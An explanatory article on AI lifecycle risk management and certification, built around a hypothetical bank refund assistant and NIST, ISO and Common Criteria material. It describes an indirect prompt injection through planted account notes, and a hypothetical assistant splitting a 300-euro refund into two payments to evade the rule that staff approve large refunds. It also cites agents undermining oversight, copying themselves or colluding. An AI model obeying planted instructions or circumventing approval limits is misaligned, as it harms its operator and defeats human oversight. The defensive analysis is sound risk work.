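# Lifecycle risk management and point-in-time certification of AI systems

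## What a certificate attests and what lifecycle risk management asks for

Lifecycle risk management means finding, measuring and reducing an AI system's risks at every stage, from planning to shutdown. Point-in-time certification is a narrower process in which an outside body assesses a system, or the organisation behind it, and issues a certificate attesting that it met stated requirements at the time. Many organisations do some of both. People disagree about how far to rely on a certificate when the system changes after approval and when attackers are trying to break it.

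"Risk" here means a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, as in *Framing Risk* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can therefore both be serious risks.

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs a customer-support assistant built on a vendor's language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The assistant reads account notes, can issue refunds of up to 200 euros, and handles 100,000 conversations a month.

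### The stages of the lifecycle

The usual list of seven stages comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and last revised it in 2024. The bank and the failures in the right-hand column are invented.

| Stage | The work | How it could go wrong at the bank |
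|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Settle the purpose, the users and the limits | The team gives the assistant power over refunds before anyone has asked who might abuse it |
| Collect and process data | Gather, clean and document data | The sample conversations come mostly from fluent writers, so the assistant misreads complaints from everyone else |
| Build or adapt the model | Train a model, or fit an existing one to the task | Developers tune the assistant to be agreeable, and it starts to pay anyone who insists |
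| Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Check the system against its requirements | Testers type ordinary questions and never try a false instruction planted in an account note |
| Deploy | Release the system to its users | The live version can reach more account records than the test version could |
| Operate and monitor | Watch the system and repair it | The bank changes its fees, and the assistant goes on quoting the old ones |
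| Retire | Shut the system down, with its data and access rights | The bank closes the chat window but leaves the assistant's login to the refund system active |

The order of the phases is not fixed. The OECD notes that teams often repeat phases and that an owner may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently. The AI lifecycle from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, also has seven phases, but it ends with an evaluation of real-world performance and has no phase for retirement. Australian government guidance, by contrast, gives retirement its own chapter, *Decommission*, which covers the whole production system and warns that an agency that shuts a system down carelessly can expose it to unauthorised access and data breaches.

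A mistake at one stage often shows up only at a later one. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of its AI risk management framework, explains that early decisions about purpose can alter how a system behaves, and that the people in charge of one part of the work often cannot see the others. In the example, the vendor knows how it trained the model but has never seen the refund tool, while the bank knows the tool but has never seen the training data. NIST adds that measuring a risk early may give a different result from measuring it later, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. Some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts.

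The central demand of the lifecycle approach is therefore that risk management continue throughout a system's life. The OECD calls on everyone with an active role in an AI system to apply systematic risk management to each phase "on an ongoing basis". NIST recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation, and deciding early whether to go ahead at all. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter on the roles of those involved, also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. Repeated testing allows corrections during the lifecycle, which an examination at the end does not.

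### Four questions about any assessment

If the bank announces that its assistant is "certified", a customer still does not know what was assessed, who assessed it, when, or what would have happened if the assistant had failed. Arguments about certification tend to mix up these four questions, and much of the disagreement goes away once people treat them separately.

Start with what the assessor looked at. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions from two international standards bodies. Under those definitions almost anything can be the object of an assessment: a product, a process, a service, a claim, a person, an organisation. For AI, four objects matter most:

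- an organisation, such as the bank, with its policies and lines of responsibility
- a process, such as the way the bank approves changes to the assistant
- a model, such as the vendor's language model by itself
- a deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, its data, its refund tool and its users

A good result for one of these does not imply a good result for the next. For example, *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI systems that control physical equipment, points out that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, concerns the organisation's management system and does not certify that any deployed system is safe or secure. An assessor can also make the mistake in the other direction, by examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of these "abstraction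 errors". The vendor's model could pass every test for harmful language and still refund money to the wrong person once it is connected to the bank's systems.

It matters who does the assessment because assessors differ in what they stand to gain. ISO/IEC distinguish three positions. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own work. A second party has an interest as a user, as the bank does when it tests the vendor's model before buying. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. If the bank hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, that is still a first-party assessment. The definitions list a regulator acting to protect consumers as an example of a second party, since it represents the users' interest.

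When to assess a system is a separate choice, although people often assume that terms such as "conformity assessment" and "audit" settle it. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes conformity assessment as something that happens before a product enters the market. Audits usually take place once a system is in use, according to *AI assurance?* (2023) from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Neither restriction follows from the international definitions. ISO/IEC use the term "surveillance" for systematically repeating assessment activities so that a statement of conformity stays valid. An outside body or another assessor can therefore assess a system once, every year, after each big change or more or less constantly.

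If a system fails to meet the requirements, the body that issued its statement of conformity can suspend or withdraw the statement. Withdrawal may take the product off the market if a law makes the certificate a condition of sale. If the certificate was only a selling point, the holder can no longer advertise it. Failing an internal review may have no consequences unless someone has the authority to stop the release. NIST says that where a system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage them. But its framework is voluntary, and the decision to stop usually falls to the people who wanted to launch the system.

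### Audit, conformity assessment and certification

These three terms have different meanings. Conformity assessment is the broadest. ISO/IEC define it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and it includes testing, inspection and certification, among other activities. It can also result in a demonstration that the requirements are not fulfilled.

In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information about the object and evaluates it objectively against predefined requirements. Certification may follow. Someone reviews the evidence and decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and if it does, an independent body issues a statement to that effect. If the provider issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that an assessment body is competent and impartial.

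So the bank could commission an audit and receive forty pages of criticism but no certificate. It could also carry out a conformity assessment itself and sign a declaration. Neither document would be a guarantee, nor would a certificate. ISO/IEC note that the assurance in a statement of conformity does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

Writers on AI use "audit" much more loosely. Brundage and colleagues use it for an examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves it for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the combination of technology and process, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the event. Some of what is called an audit in AI would not count as one in an older field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research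 on auditing whole AI systems, set three conditions: an independent auditor, systematic use of a standard or certification, and evaluation of system-level risks at the level of the system. Most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures reflect a young research literature more than commercial practice. Readers can still use the three conditions to check what an AI company means when it announces an "audit".

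### A framework is a process and a certificate is a statement

A risk management framework is a structured, ongoing process by which an organisation finds, measures, treats and tracks risks. A certificate is a dated statement. An organisation can have either one without the other, so comparing them as if they were rival products leads to confusion.

The bank might have a team that reads a sample of conversations every week, traces the cause of each wrong refund and changes the assistant accordingly, though no outsider has ever reviewed the assistant. Its risks may be well under control, but customers have only the bank's assurance of that. Or the bank might hold a certificate from a laboratory that tested the assistant in March, while nobody has checked the assistant since. The certificate would still be accurate about March, but it may be of little use in November. A bank could also have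 both the team and the certificate, or neither.

An organisation's claim that it "uses a framework" is weak evidence by itself. NIST says that organisations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions in the companion guide to its framework as suit them, and that the actions in the framework are not a checklist. This lets a hospital or a bank adapt the framework, but it also means that two organisations can both truthfully claim to follow it while doing very different amounts of work. A certificate has an advantage here because it ties a claim to named requirements and to somebody outside the organisation who checked them.

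A certificate can also cover a risk management process, and lawmakers can require both. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, risk management throughout its lifecycle, and a new assessment after a substantial change.

### Why a result stops holding

An assessment result can go out of date because the system changes, its surroundings change, or attackers learn something new. Computer security has dealt with all three for decades, notably under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating and certifying the security of IT products.

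Changes to the system are the simplest to grasp. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a Common Criteria certificate applies only to specified versions and configurations of a product, so a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1. Common Criteria's guidance on keeping certificates current (2004) lists a product with patches for discovered bugs among its examples of a changed product. For the bank, a new model from the vendor is an obvious change, but a rewritten instruction or a higher refund limit is also a change. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, notes that a certificate has to be detailed enough to be meaningful, but that more detailed certificates generally may expire sooner.

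A system's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. The Common Criteria also treat the same basic version on a different hardware or software platform as a changed product. An AI system's surroundings include its users and what they type. If the bank buys a smaller bank, thousands of new customers may ask the assistant about accounts it has never encountered. The traffic then differs from the traffic in the test, even though nobody has attacked the system. Such unplanned change over time, in a system's inputs or its behaviour, is usually called drift.

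New attacks can emerge without a change in either. CCDB, the body that develops the Common Criteria, explains in *Certificate Validity* (2021) that as threats evolve, a certificate no longer captures a product's resistance to new attacks, so it is technically valid only at the time of issue. The board had already decided to limit how long mutually recognised certificates last, with effect from June 2019. Japan's certification scheme has a separate procedure for this problem, called "re-assessment". According to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, it is used when a product has not changed but the attacks against it have, while "maintenance" is for a product that has changed in ways with little effect on security.

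Unlike customers, attackers search for cases the testers missed and reuse the ones they find. Customers encounter a weakness only when their ordinary questions happen to trigger it. Drift may make this more or less frequent, even though no one is targeting the weakness.

Suppose one ordinary conversation in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the assistant wrongly pay out 200 euros, and all other conversations are harmless. Let *q(x)* be the share of traffic made up of conversation *x*, and *L(x)* the loss it causes. The average loss per conversation is the sum of *q(x)L(x)* over all conversations, here 200/10,000, or 0.02 euros. At 100,000 conversations a month, the bank loses about 2,000 euros, which it may well accept. A test on a fair sample of ordinary traffic estimates this average loss per conversation.

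An attacker who discovers the phrase is not bound by *q(x)* and can choose the conversation with the largest loss every time. The loss per conversation is then 200 euros, ten thousand times the average. If the phrase keeps working and nothing else stops the payments, 500 such conversations, about half a percent of a month's traffic, cost the bank 100,000 euros. The assistant has not changed, and the test result is still a correct measurement of what ordinary customers do.

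This also makes the third kind of expiry hard to notice. The bank can log its own updates and compare this month's questions with last month's, but neither record will show a stranger's discovery until the stranger uses it.

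## Organising the work with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

To catch a stranger's discovery early, the bank needs someone looking for it and someone with the power to stop the refunds. A risk management framework is largely a way to assign such responsibilities in advance. NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF 1.0, on 26 January 2023. Congress had called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency sought public comment on a concept paper and two drafts and held three workshops before the release. The framework is written for all sectors and uses, so a bank and a hospital start from the same text.

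### The four functions

The Core of the framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes something the organisation should have in place or have done, but the organisation decides how to do it. Govern 1.6, for example, covers keeping an inventory of AI systems.

| Function | Categories / subcategories | The work | Who does it | When | What goes on file |
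|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 / 19 | Set policies, roles and the amount of risk the organisation will bear | Senior leaders and managers | First, then throughout | Policies, named roles, the inventory, a review schedule |
| Map | 5 / 18 | Describe the system, its setting and what could go wrong | A mixed team, with advice from users and others outside it | Before the decision to go ahead, and again as circumstances change | Purpose, limits, likelihood and size of each impact |
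| Measure | 4 / 22 | Test for the risks and track them | Testers, including people who did not build the system | Before release and regularly in operation | Test sets, metrics, results, risks nobody could measure |
| Manage | 4 / 13 | Decide what to do about each risk, and do it | The people responsible for the risk and for stopping the system | From the decision to go ahead until shutdown | Treatment plans, remaining risks, incident records |

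Govern comes first because the other functions depend on people with authority. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, which makes it harder to launch a system without anyone deciding to. Other subcategories cover staff training, the safe retirement of systems and contingency plans for supplier failures, which the bank would need if its vendor's model failed.

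In Map, the team writes down what the system is for, where it will operate, what it cannot do and whom it might harm. The record also covers parts bought from others. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The bank might conclude that a web form could handle refunds just as well.

Measure is the largest function, and 13 of its 22 subcategories sit in a single category covering properties such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and bias. Testers begin with the most significant risks and record those they will not or cannot measure, so that a later reader doesn't mistake an untested risk for a small one. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another department is enough. The Core contains no test procedures.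 According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST has since drafted the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own procedures, and took comments on it until October 2026.

In the Manage function, the organisation first decides whether the system does its job and whether the work should proceed. It then ranks the risks and chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also documents the risk that remains for buyers and users. Such records are often kept in a risk register, which lists risks with their owners and planned responses. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide to technology risk in general, Witte (2026) explains how registers kept lower down in an organisation can contribute to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. This is useful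 at a bank, where the people who run the assistant may never meet the people who are accountable for its losses.

NIST expects most users to move from the Govern function to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but allows them to perform the functions in any order once governance is in place.

### Work after release

Several subcategories apply only once a system is running. Under Measure 2.4, the behaviour of the system and its components should be "monitored when in production". Measure 3.1 covers the people and methods needed to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". Manage 4.3 reads in part: "Incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities." Manage 2.4 calls for someone to be responsible for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. Under Manage 3.2, the bank would also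 keep monitoring the vendor's pre-trained model, even if the bank's own code never changed.

These results are supposed to go back into Map. NIST makes it "incumbent" on users to keep applying that function as the context, the system's capabilities and the risks evolve. Under Map 5.1, users estimate the likelihood and size of each impact. These estimates can draw on past uses, public incident reports and outside feedback, so users should update them when a new incident occurs.

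But the framework has no fixed trigger for the return. The organisation chooses how often to review its risk management (Govern 1.5) and judges whether a change matters. A bank that reviews once a year has determined a frequency, even if attackers need only a week to find a new technique. The framework allows continuous assessment, which NIST (2026) has since supported with a mathematical proof about AI security, but it doesn't oblige anyone to assess as often as attackers find new techniques.

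### An unauthorised refund, from Govern back to Map

Suppose the bank applies all four functions to the risk that the assistant refunds money to someone who isn't owed it. The figures are invented.

Under Govern, the board decides to tolerate losses of up to 5,000 euros a month from mistaken refunds in ordinary traffic and up to 15,000 euros from any one attack. The head of customer operations becomes the risk owner, with authority to switch off the refund tool without approval. The board's minutes record all this.

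Under Map, people from operations, fraud prevention and IT write down that the assistant may refund wrongly charged fees of up to 200 euros. For ordinary traffic, they use the earlier estimate of one mistaken refund in 10,000 conversations. At that rate, losses stay well within the limit. They also record that they don't know how likely a deliberate attack is. They can still estimate that a repeated trick could cost 100,000 euros, more than six times what the board will accept.

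Under Measure, testers who did not build the assistant run 20,000 ordinary conversations and find two mistaken refunds, in line with the estimate. Then they try 300 times to cheat it. Six attempts succeed, all through a false instruction planted in an account note. The developers block those six. The testers file the conversations and results, and record that they can't tell how many other tricks exist.

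Under Manage, the owner chooses how to respond to the risk. She could avoid it by removing the refund tool, or transfer part of it to an insurer. She can't accept it, because the possible loss exceeds the board's limit, so she decides to mitigate it. The assistant normally pays about 50 refunds a day, so the bank adds a simple program, separate from the language model, that stops automatic refunds for the day once the count reaches 60 and passes the rest to staff. Whatever trick an attacker finds, it can cost the bank at most 60 × 200 = 12,000 euros a day. The loss from an attack stays within the board's limit only if staff investigate before the count restarts the next morning.

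In the fourth month, the count of refunds reaches 60 by eleven one morning. Of these, 47 refunds, worth 9,400 euros, went to accounts with the same odd sentence in their notes. The owner switches the tool off, and the bank tells the vendor and the affected customers. The team returns to Map and can now fill in the blank next to "likelihood of attack" with a first estimate. The testers add the sentence to their test set, and the developers stop the assistant from reading free-text notes before it pays.

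A few weeks later the marketing department raises the refund limit to 500 euros. The language model hasn't changed and still passes every old test, but the worst day would now cost 30,000 euros, twice the board's limit for an attack. Going back to Map would reveal this, because the written description of what the assistant may do is now wrong.

### What the framework leaves to the organisation

Every number in the example came from the bank. NIST sets no risk thresholds, and under Map 1.5 organisations determine their own tolerances. If the board had set its limit for an attack at 500,000 euros, the owner could have skipped the daily ceiling, recorded the risk as accepted and cited many of the same subcategories.

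There is also no certificate for following the framework, so a company that wants one has to use another standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Nor is there a penalty for ignoring the framework, although a voluntary document can gain some force if outsiders begin to judge companies by it. Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might treat a related NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity as a de facto benchmark. The same could happen to the AI RMF.

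The argument for this openness is that no single threshold would suit every organisation. A limit in euros makes no sense for a system that reads X-rays, and a limit written for chatbots may not suit next year's systems. A small firm can also start with a few of the 72 subcategories rather than attempt them all. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a slide presentation by the head of NIST's AI standards division, quotes favourable comments that companies sent to the White House in 2025. Schneider Electric argued that self-assessment lets organisations manage the risks of their own uses, while the framework gives them a common language. PepsiCo praised the framework as a tool for promoting flexible, risk-based policies, including abroad. These companies have an interest in assessing themselves, and none of the quoted comments reports a fall in failures, but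 their point about different uses is still a good one.

The case against the framework is that an organisation can complete the paperwork without reducing the risk. The wording of the Core gives this criticism some support. Of its 72 subcategories, 36 call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 in Map, and a team could write up most of Map without ever trying to trick the assistant. Only Measure 2.6 includes a limit on the remaining risk, and the organisation sets that limit itself.

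Documents are still useful. The marketing department's mistake was easy to spot because somebody had written down the old refund limit. NIST also included a safeguard against box-ticking in Measure 2.13, under which organisations evaluate whether their tests and metrics are effective. But the organisation that did the testing can also do this evaluation, and it may prefer not to find out that its tests are ineffective.

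There is little evidence on which side is right. No published study appears to compare failures at organisations that use the framework with failures at those that don't. NIST's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, links to examples of organisations using it, which are evidence of use but not of effect. Schlenoff lists a NIST report called *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, and the title suggests that even the method for evaluating the impact of standards is still under discussion.

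Incident response provides some indirect evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). More than three years after the framework set out roles and incident procedures, participants still discussed gaps in preparedness and response, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users was still listed as future work. So publishing the desired outcomes did not bring them about across the field. However, the workshop did not compare those who use the framework with those who don't, and those who use it may be better prepared.

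The criticism is strongest when nobody outside the organisation reviews the work. In the United States, the OCC is the federal supervisor of national banks, and in November it published a framework for its examiners to evaluate how banks use AI, including in payments and customer service (OCC, 2026). The framework includes illustrative risk tiers and a component on internal audit and independent challenge. An examiner can ask to see the test of the refund ceiling, which NIST will not do.

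ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that Schlenoff dates to February 2023, has a similar purpose to the NIST framework. It adapts ISO 31000, a standard for managing any kind of risk, to AI. An organisation sets the context and its risk criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, while monitoring, consulting and keeping records throughout. A bank that already uses ISO 31000 for its other risks may find this easier to adopt, because it can add AI to its existing process. The NIST framework has more detail on matters particular to AI, such as human oversight and a system's knowledge limits. Both are guidance, with no requirements for a certifier to check, and both let the organisation choose its own risk criteria.

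### Where the framework stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text. NIST is revising it but lists no version 1.1 or 2.0, although some other websites describe one. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work, and its programme page, updated on 30 September, has no announcement of a new version.

The revision goes back at least to the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the Core, this would mainly affect Govern 3, on diversity in the workforce and in decision-making, and Map 1.2, on the make-up of the team that studies the context. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not occur in the Core, though an editor might also look at Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. The requested deletions do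 not affect the subcategories on monitoring, incidents or shutdown, and the request does not mention thresholds or certificates. NIST could change more than the White House asked for. More than sixteen months have passed without a new text, which somewhat weakens the argument that voluntary guidance adapts quickly.

On 29 September 2026 the president signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST now writes "super intelligence" on its programme page, though the contact listed there is still the "NIST AI RMF Team". "SI" in a new NIST document does not mean a more powerful kind of system.

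NIST has been adding to the framework through profiles, which adapt it to one technology or sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. The next, for critical infrastructure, is so far only a two-page plan and an invitation to contribute. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, set out the plan in April, with emphasis on "adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages". One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that its developers harden against hostile input and that someone watches for drift, meaning changes in the environment beyond the conditions in which the system was verified.

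The draft that Crowell wrote about, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is easy to confuse with these, but it adapts NIST's cybersecurity framework. Its three areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It is now called NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*, after the NIST centre that held working sessions on it in 2026.

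NIST is also drafting guidance and templates for public-facing documents about AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). It plans to give them to a standards organisation after further comments. Common templates would make it easier for customers to compare vendors, but customers could not tell from them whether a vendor had tested its claims.

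AI systems increasingly act by themselves, which is a harder problem for the revision. Schlenoff calls governance approaches designed for predictive AI "brittle" now that agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks, and notes that there are no consensus standards for agents yet. The bank's assistant already makes payments without a person approving each one.

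## Identifying the risks of a generative system

Under the Map function, a team writes down what could go wrong before anyone tests for it. A team that starts without a list may think only of failures it has already seen, so NIST has published one. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST, 2024) lists 12 risks of systems that produce text, images, sound or other content. It also suggests 212 actions, spread over 49 of the parent framework's 72 subcategories.

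NIST prepared the Generative AI Profile with a public working group that had four topics: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from). The profile's actions reflect those topics. More than 30 mention provenance, which matters a great deal to a newspaper but little to a bank that gives refunds. The profile lists no actions under Measure 2.4, the subcategory on monitoring a system in production, although Manage 4.1 has several on the same subject.

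### Twelve risks in four groups

NIST lists the risks in alphabetical order, which makes them hard to remember. This table groups them by the kind of trouble they cause.

| Group | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The system serves its users badly | Confabulation | False or self-contradictory statements in a confident tone |
| | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Prejudice, worse results for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform |
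| | Human-AI configuration | People who trust the system too much or too little, take it for a person or grow attached to it |
| People get harmful things out of it | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
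| | Information integrity | Falsehoods on a large scale, whether deliberate or not |
| Attackers or suppliers introduce a weakness | Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to hack the AI system itself |
| | Value chain and component integration | Outside models, data or software that nobody has vetted or can trace |
| Other people bear the cost | Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and inferences about things a person never disclosed |
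| | Intellectual property | Copies of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| | Environmental impacts | The energy and carbon cost of training and running models |

In a footnote, NIST groups the risks differently, into malfunctions, misuse by people and effects on society. Data privacy appears under all three. A model can accidentally repeat personal data from its training set, a thief can extract that data on purpose, and mass collection of training data affects people who have never used the system. A single department at the bank could hardly manage all three kinds of privacy risk.

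Information security also combines two problems, since an AI system can be a hacker's tool or a hacker's target. The bank is mostly worried about its system being a target. NIST describes one such attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies input that makes a system behave in ways its owner didn't intend. The attacker can type the input into the system, which is direct prompt injection, or hide it in material that the system will read later, which is indirect. The false instruction in the account note was an indirect prompt injection.

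### Stage, scope, source and time scale

NIST describes four dimensions along which risks vary but does not place the 12 risks on them. Each organisation has to do this itself, because a risk's position depends on the model and its use.

- *Lifecycle stage*: design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning.
- *Scope*: a single model or system, one particular use of it, or a whole "ecosystem" of organisations.
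- *Source*: the model's design, training or operation, its inputs, its outputs, human behaviour, or the interaction between people and the system.
- *Time scale*: sudden or gradual.

The planted instruction arises in operation, when a malicious person puts it in an input, and the loss is sudden. The risk is specific to one use, because the same trick against an assistant without a refund tool would cost the bank no refunds. Poor service for customers who write less fluently starts in the training data, affects every use of the model that involves such customers, and may take months to show up in complaint figures. The bank needs an automatic stop for the planted instruction, while a monthly comparison may be enough for the service problem.

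Scope is the easiest dimension to overlook. If 20 banks build on the same vendor's model, a phrase that causes one assistant to fail may cause the other 19 to fail in the same week. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this kind of shared dependence. Each bank could miss this risk even if it listed its own risks thoroughly.

### How a suggested action is built

Every suggested action has an identifier, a description and tags for the risks it addresses. The identifier points to a subcategory of the parent framework. Below each group of actions, NIST lists the kinds of work involved, such as AI deployment or governance, so readers can tell who should act.

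Action GV-1.3-002 is to set minimum performance thresholds and check them before release as part of the "go" or "no-go" decision. At the bank, the board might rule out a launch if the assistant misstates more than 1% of fees. "GV" stands for Govern, 1.3 is the subcategory on how much risk management an organisation needs given the risk it will tolerate, and 002 marks the second action in that subcategory. The action is tagged CBRN information, confabulation and dangerous content, and the work belongs to governance and oversight.

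MS-2.5-006 applies mainly after release. It falls under Measure 2.5, which covers whether a system is valid and reliable and what its limits are. Under this action, an organisation regularly reviews its safeguards and its original reasons for judging the system safe to deploy, especially when the system operates in novel circumstances. The action is tagged for information security and dangerous content, and domain experts and testers carry it out. At the bank, such a review would catch marketing's higher refund limit, provided the approval record listed the old limit among the reasons.

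Both actions leave gaps for the organisation to fill. NIST doesn't specify how often "regularly" means, and it doesn't list operation and monitoring among the kinds of work under Measure 2.5, although the people who run a system are often the first to notice new circumstances. A bank that looks up only the actions tagged for information security will miss GV-1.3-002 and its advice to set a minimum threshold before launch.

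### A risk register for the bank's assistant

Before launch, the bank turns the list into a register. The entries and figures are invented.

| Risk and NIST heading | Source | Stage | People affected | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A planted instruction triggers refunds (information security) | An attacker, through account notes | Operation | The bank, and customers whose notes the attacker altered | Automatic refunds per day | 60, then the tool stops | Head of customer operations |
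| 2. The assistant misstates a fee (confabulation) | The model's output | Operation | Customers who act on the answer | Errors in a weekly sample of 400 answers about fees | At most 4 | Head of pricing |
| 3. Less fluent writers get worse help (harmful bias) | Sample conversations | Data collection | Customers writing in a second language | Gap in the share of complaints handled correctly | 3 percentage points | Head of complaints |
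| 4. The vendor trains models on customers' conversations (data privacy) | The vendor contract | Planning | Everyone who uses the assistant | Contract terms on reuse of data | No reuse | Head of legal affairs |
| 5. The vendor changes the model without notice (value chain) | The supplier | Operation | Everyone who uses the assistant | Model version, logged with each conversation | No customers on an untested version | Head of IT |
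| 6. Staff approve refunds without checking them (human-AI configuration) | Staff habits | Operation | The bank and its customers | False claims caught, out of 20 planted each month | At least 18 | Head of fraud prevention |

A threshold is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people. If 10,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations concern fees, an error rate of 1% means 100 customers get wrong information. The head of pricing may find that acceptable for a card replacement fee but not for a mortgage penalty, in which case the row should be split in two.

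Some risks will have no good measure. Under MS-1.1-009, an organisation records these risks and explains why it can't measure them. The bank could record the weakness shared by all the banks that use its vendor, even though it can't count them.

A one-time review can settle row 4. A lawyer reads the contract, and the answer holds until the bank signs a new one, provided the vendor honors the current terms. The results for rows 2 and 3 are less durable. A reviewer can measure errors and gaps at launch, but the result for fees may become outdated when the bank changes its prices, and the result for less fluent writers when it takes on customers from elsewhere. The bank knows about both events in advance, so it can schedule a new review for each.

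For row 5, a reviewer can confirm that the bank's software refuses to connect customers to an unknown version of the model, but can't know what the vendor will release in June. Row 6 is worse because a review at launch may give too favourable a result, as the staff are new to the task and probably at their most careful. NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI over time, partly because it is becoming more reliable. Someone who has checked 500 correct refunds in a row may check the next one less carefully.

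Row 1 covers both the program that enforces the daily limit of 60 refunds and the language model. The program works however an attack is worded, so a competent reviewer can test it once and rely on the result until someone changes the program, its settings or the refund tool. No single review can establish how many tricks would work on the language model, or whether an attacker will soon find one.

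### What a list from 2024 leaves out

NIST included only risks for which there was already empirical evidence in 2024, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This was reasonable, since a list of every imaginable risk would be too long to use, but it ties the list to the systems of its time. On biological weapons, for example, NIST cited research in which language models gave attackers minimal help beyond a search engine, and specified that this finding applied to the models available at the time of the tests.

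The clearest gap concerns agents, AI systems that use tools to act towards a goal. The term "autonomous agents" appears only once in the 212 actions, in MS-2.7-001, in a long list of security concerns that also includes eavesdropping and model theft.

An agent can cause trouble without making a false statement or being attacked. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls this a "control incident", in which one or more agents take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, though neither the operator nor an adversary directed them to.

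Suppose the bank owes a customer 300 euros. The assistant can pay at most 200 euros at a time, and the bank wants its staff to decide on anything larger. The assistant pays 150 euros twice and closes the complaint. The customer has the right amount, everything the assistant wrote was true, and the day's refund count has risen by only two. But the assistant has bypassed the rule that staff decide on large refunds, and none of the six rows in the register would show it. None of the 12 NIST headings obviously covers this either, although NIST does count the model's own operation among the sources of risk. The bank needs a seventh row, with a measure such as the number of accounts that receive two automatic refunds in a week.

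### Later profiles

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has written two profiles that go further than NIST's. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large models that others build on. The bank would use it mainly to work out what to ask its vendor. Version 1.1 was the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, so the team has planned for the profile to go out of date.

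The second Berkeley profile, from February 2026, deals with agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile states that approaches centred on the model cannot adequately address systems that make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals. The risks it covers include agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or collude with other agents, and false information that spreads from one agent to the next.

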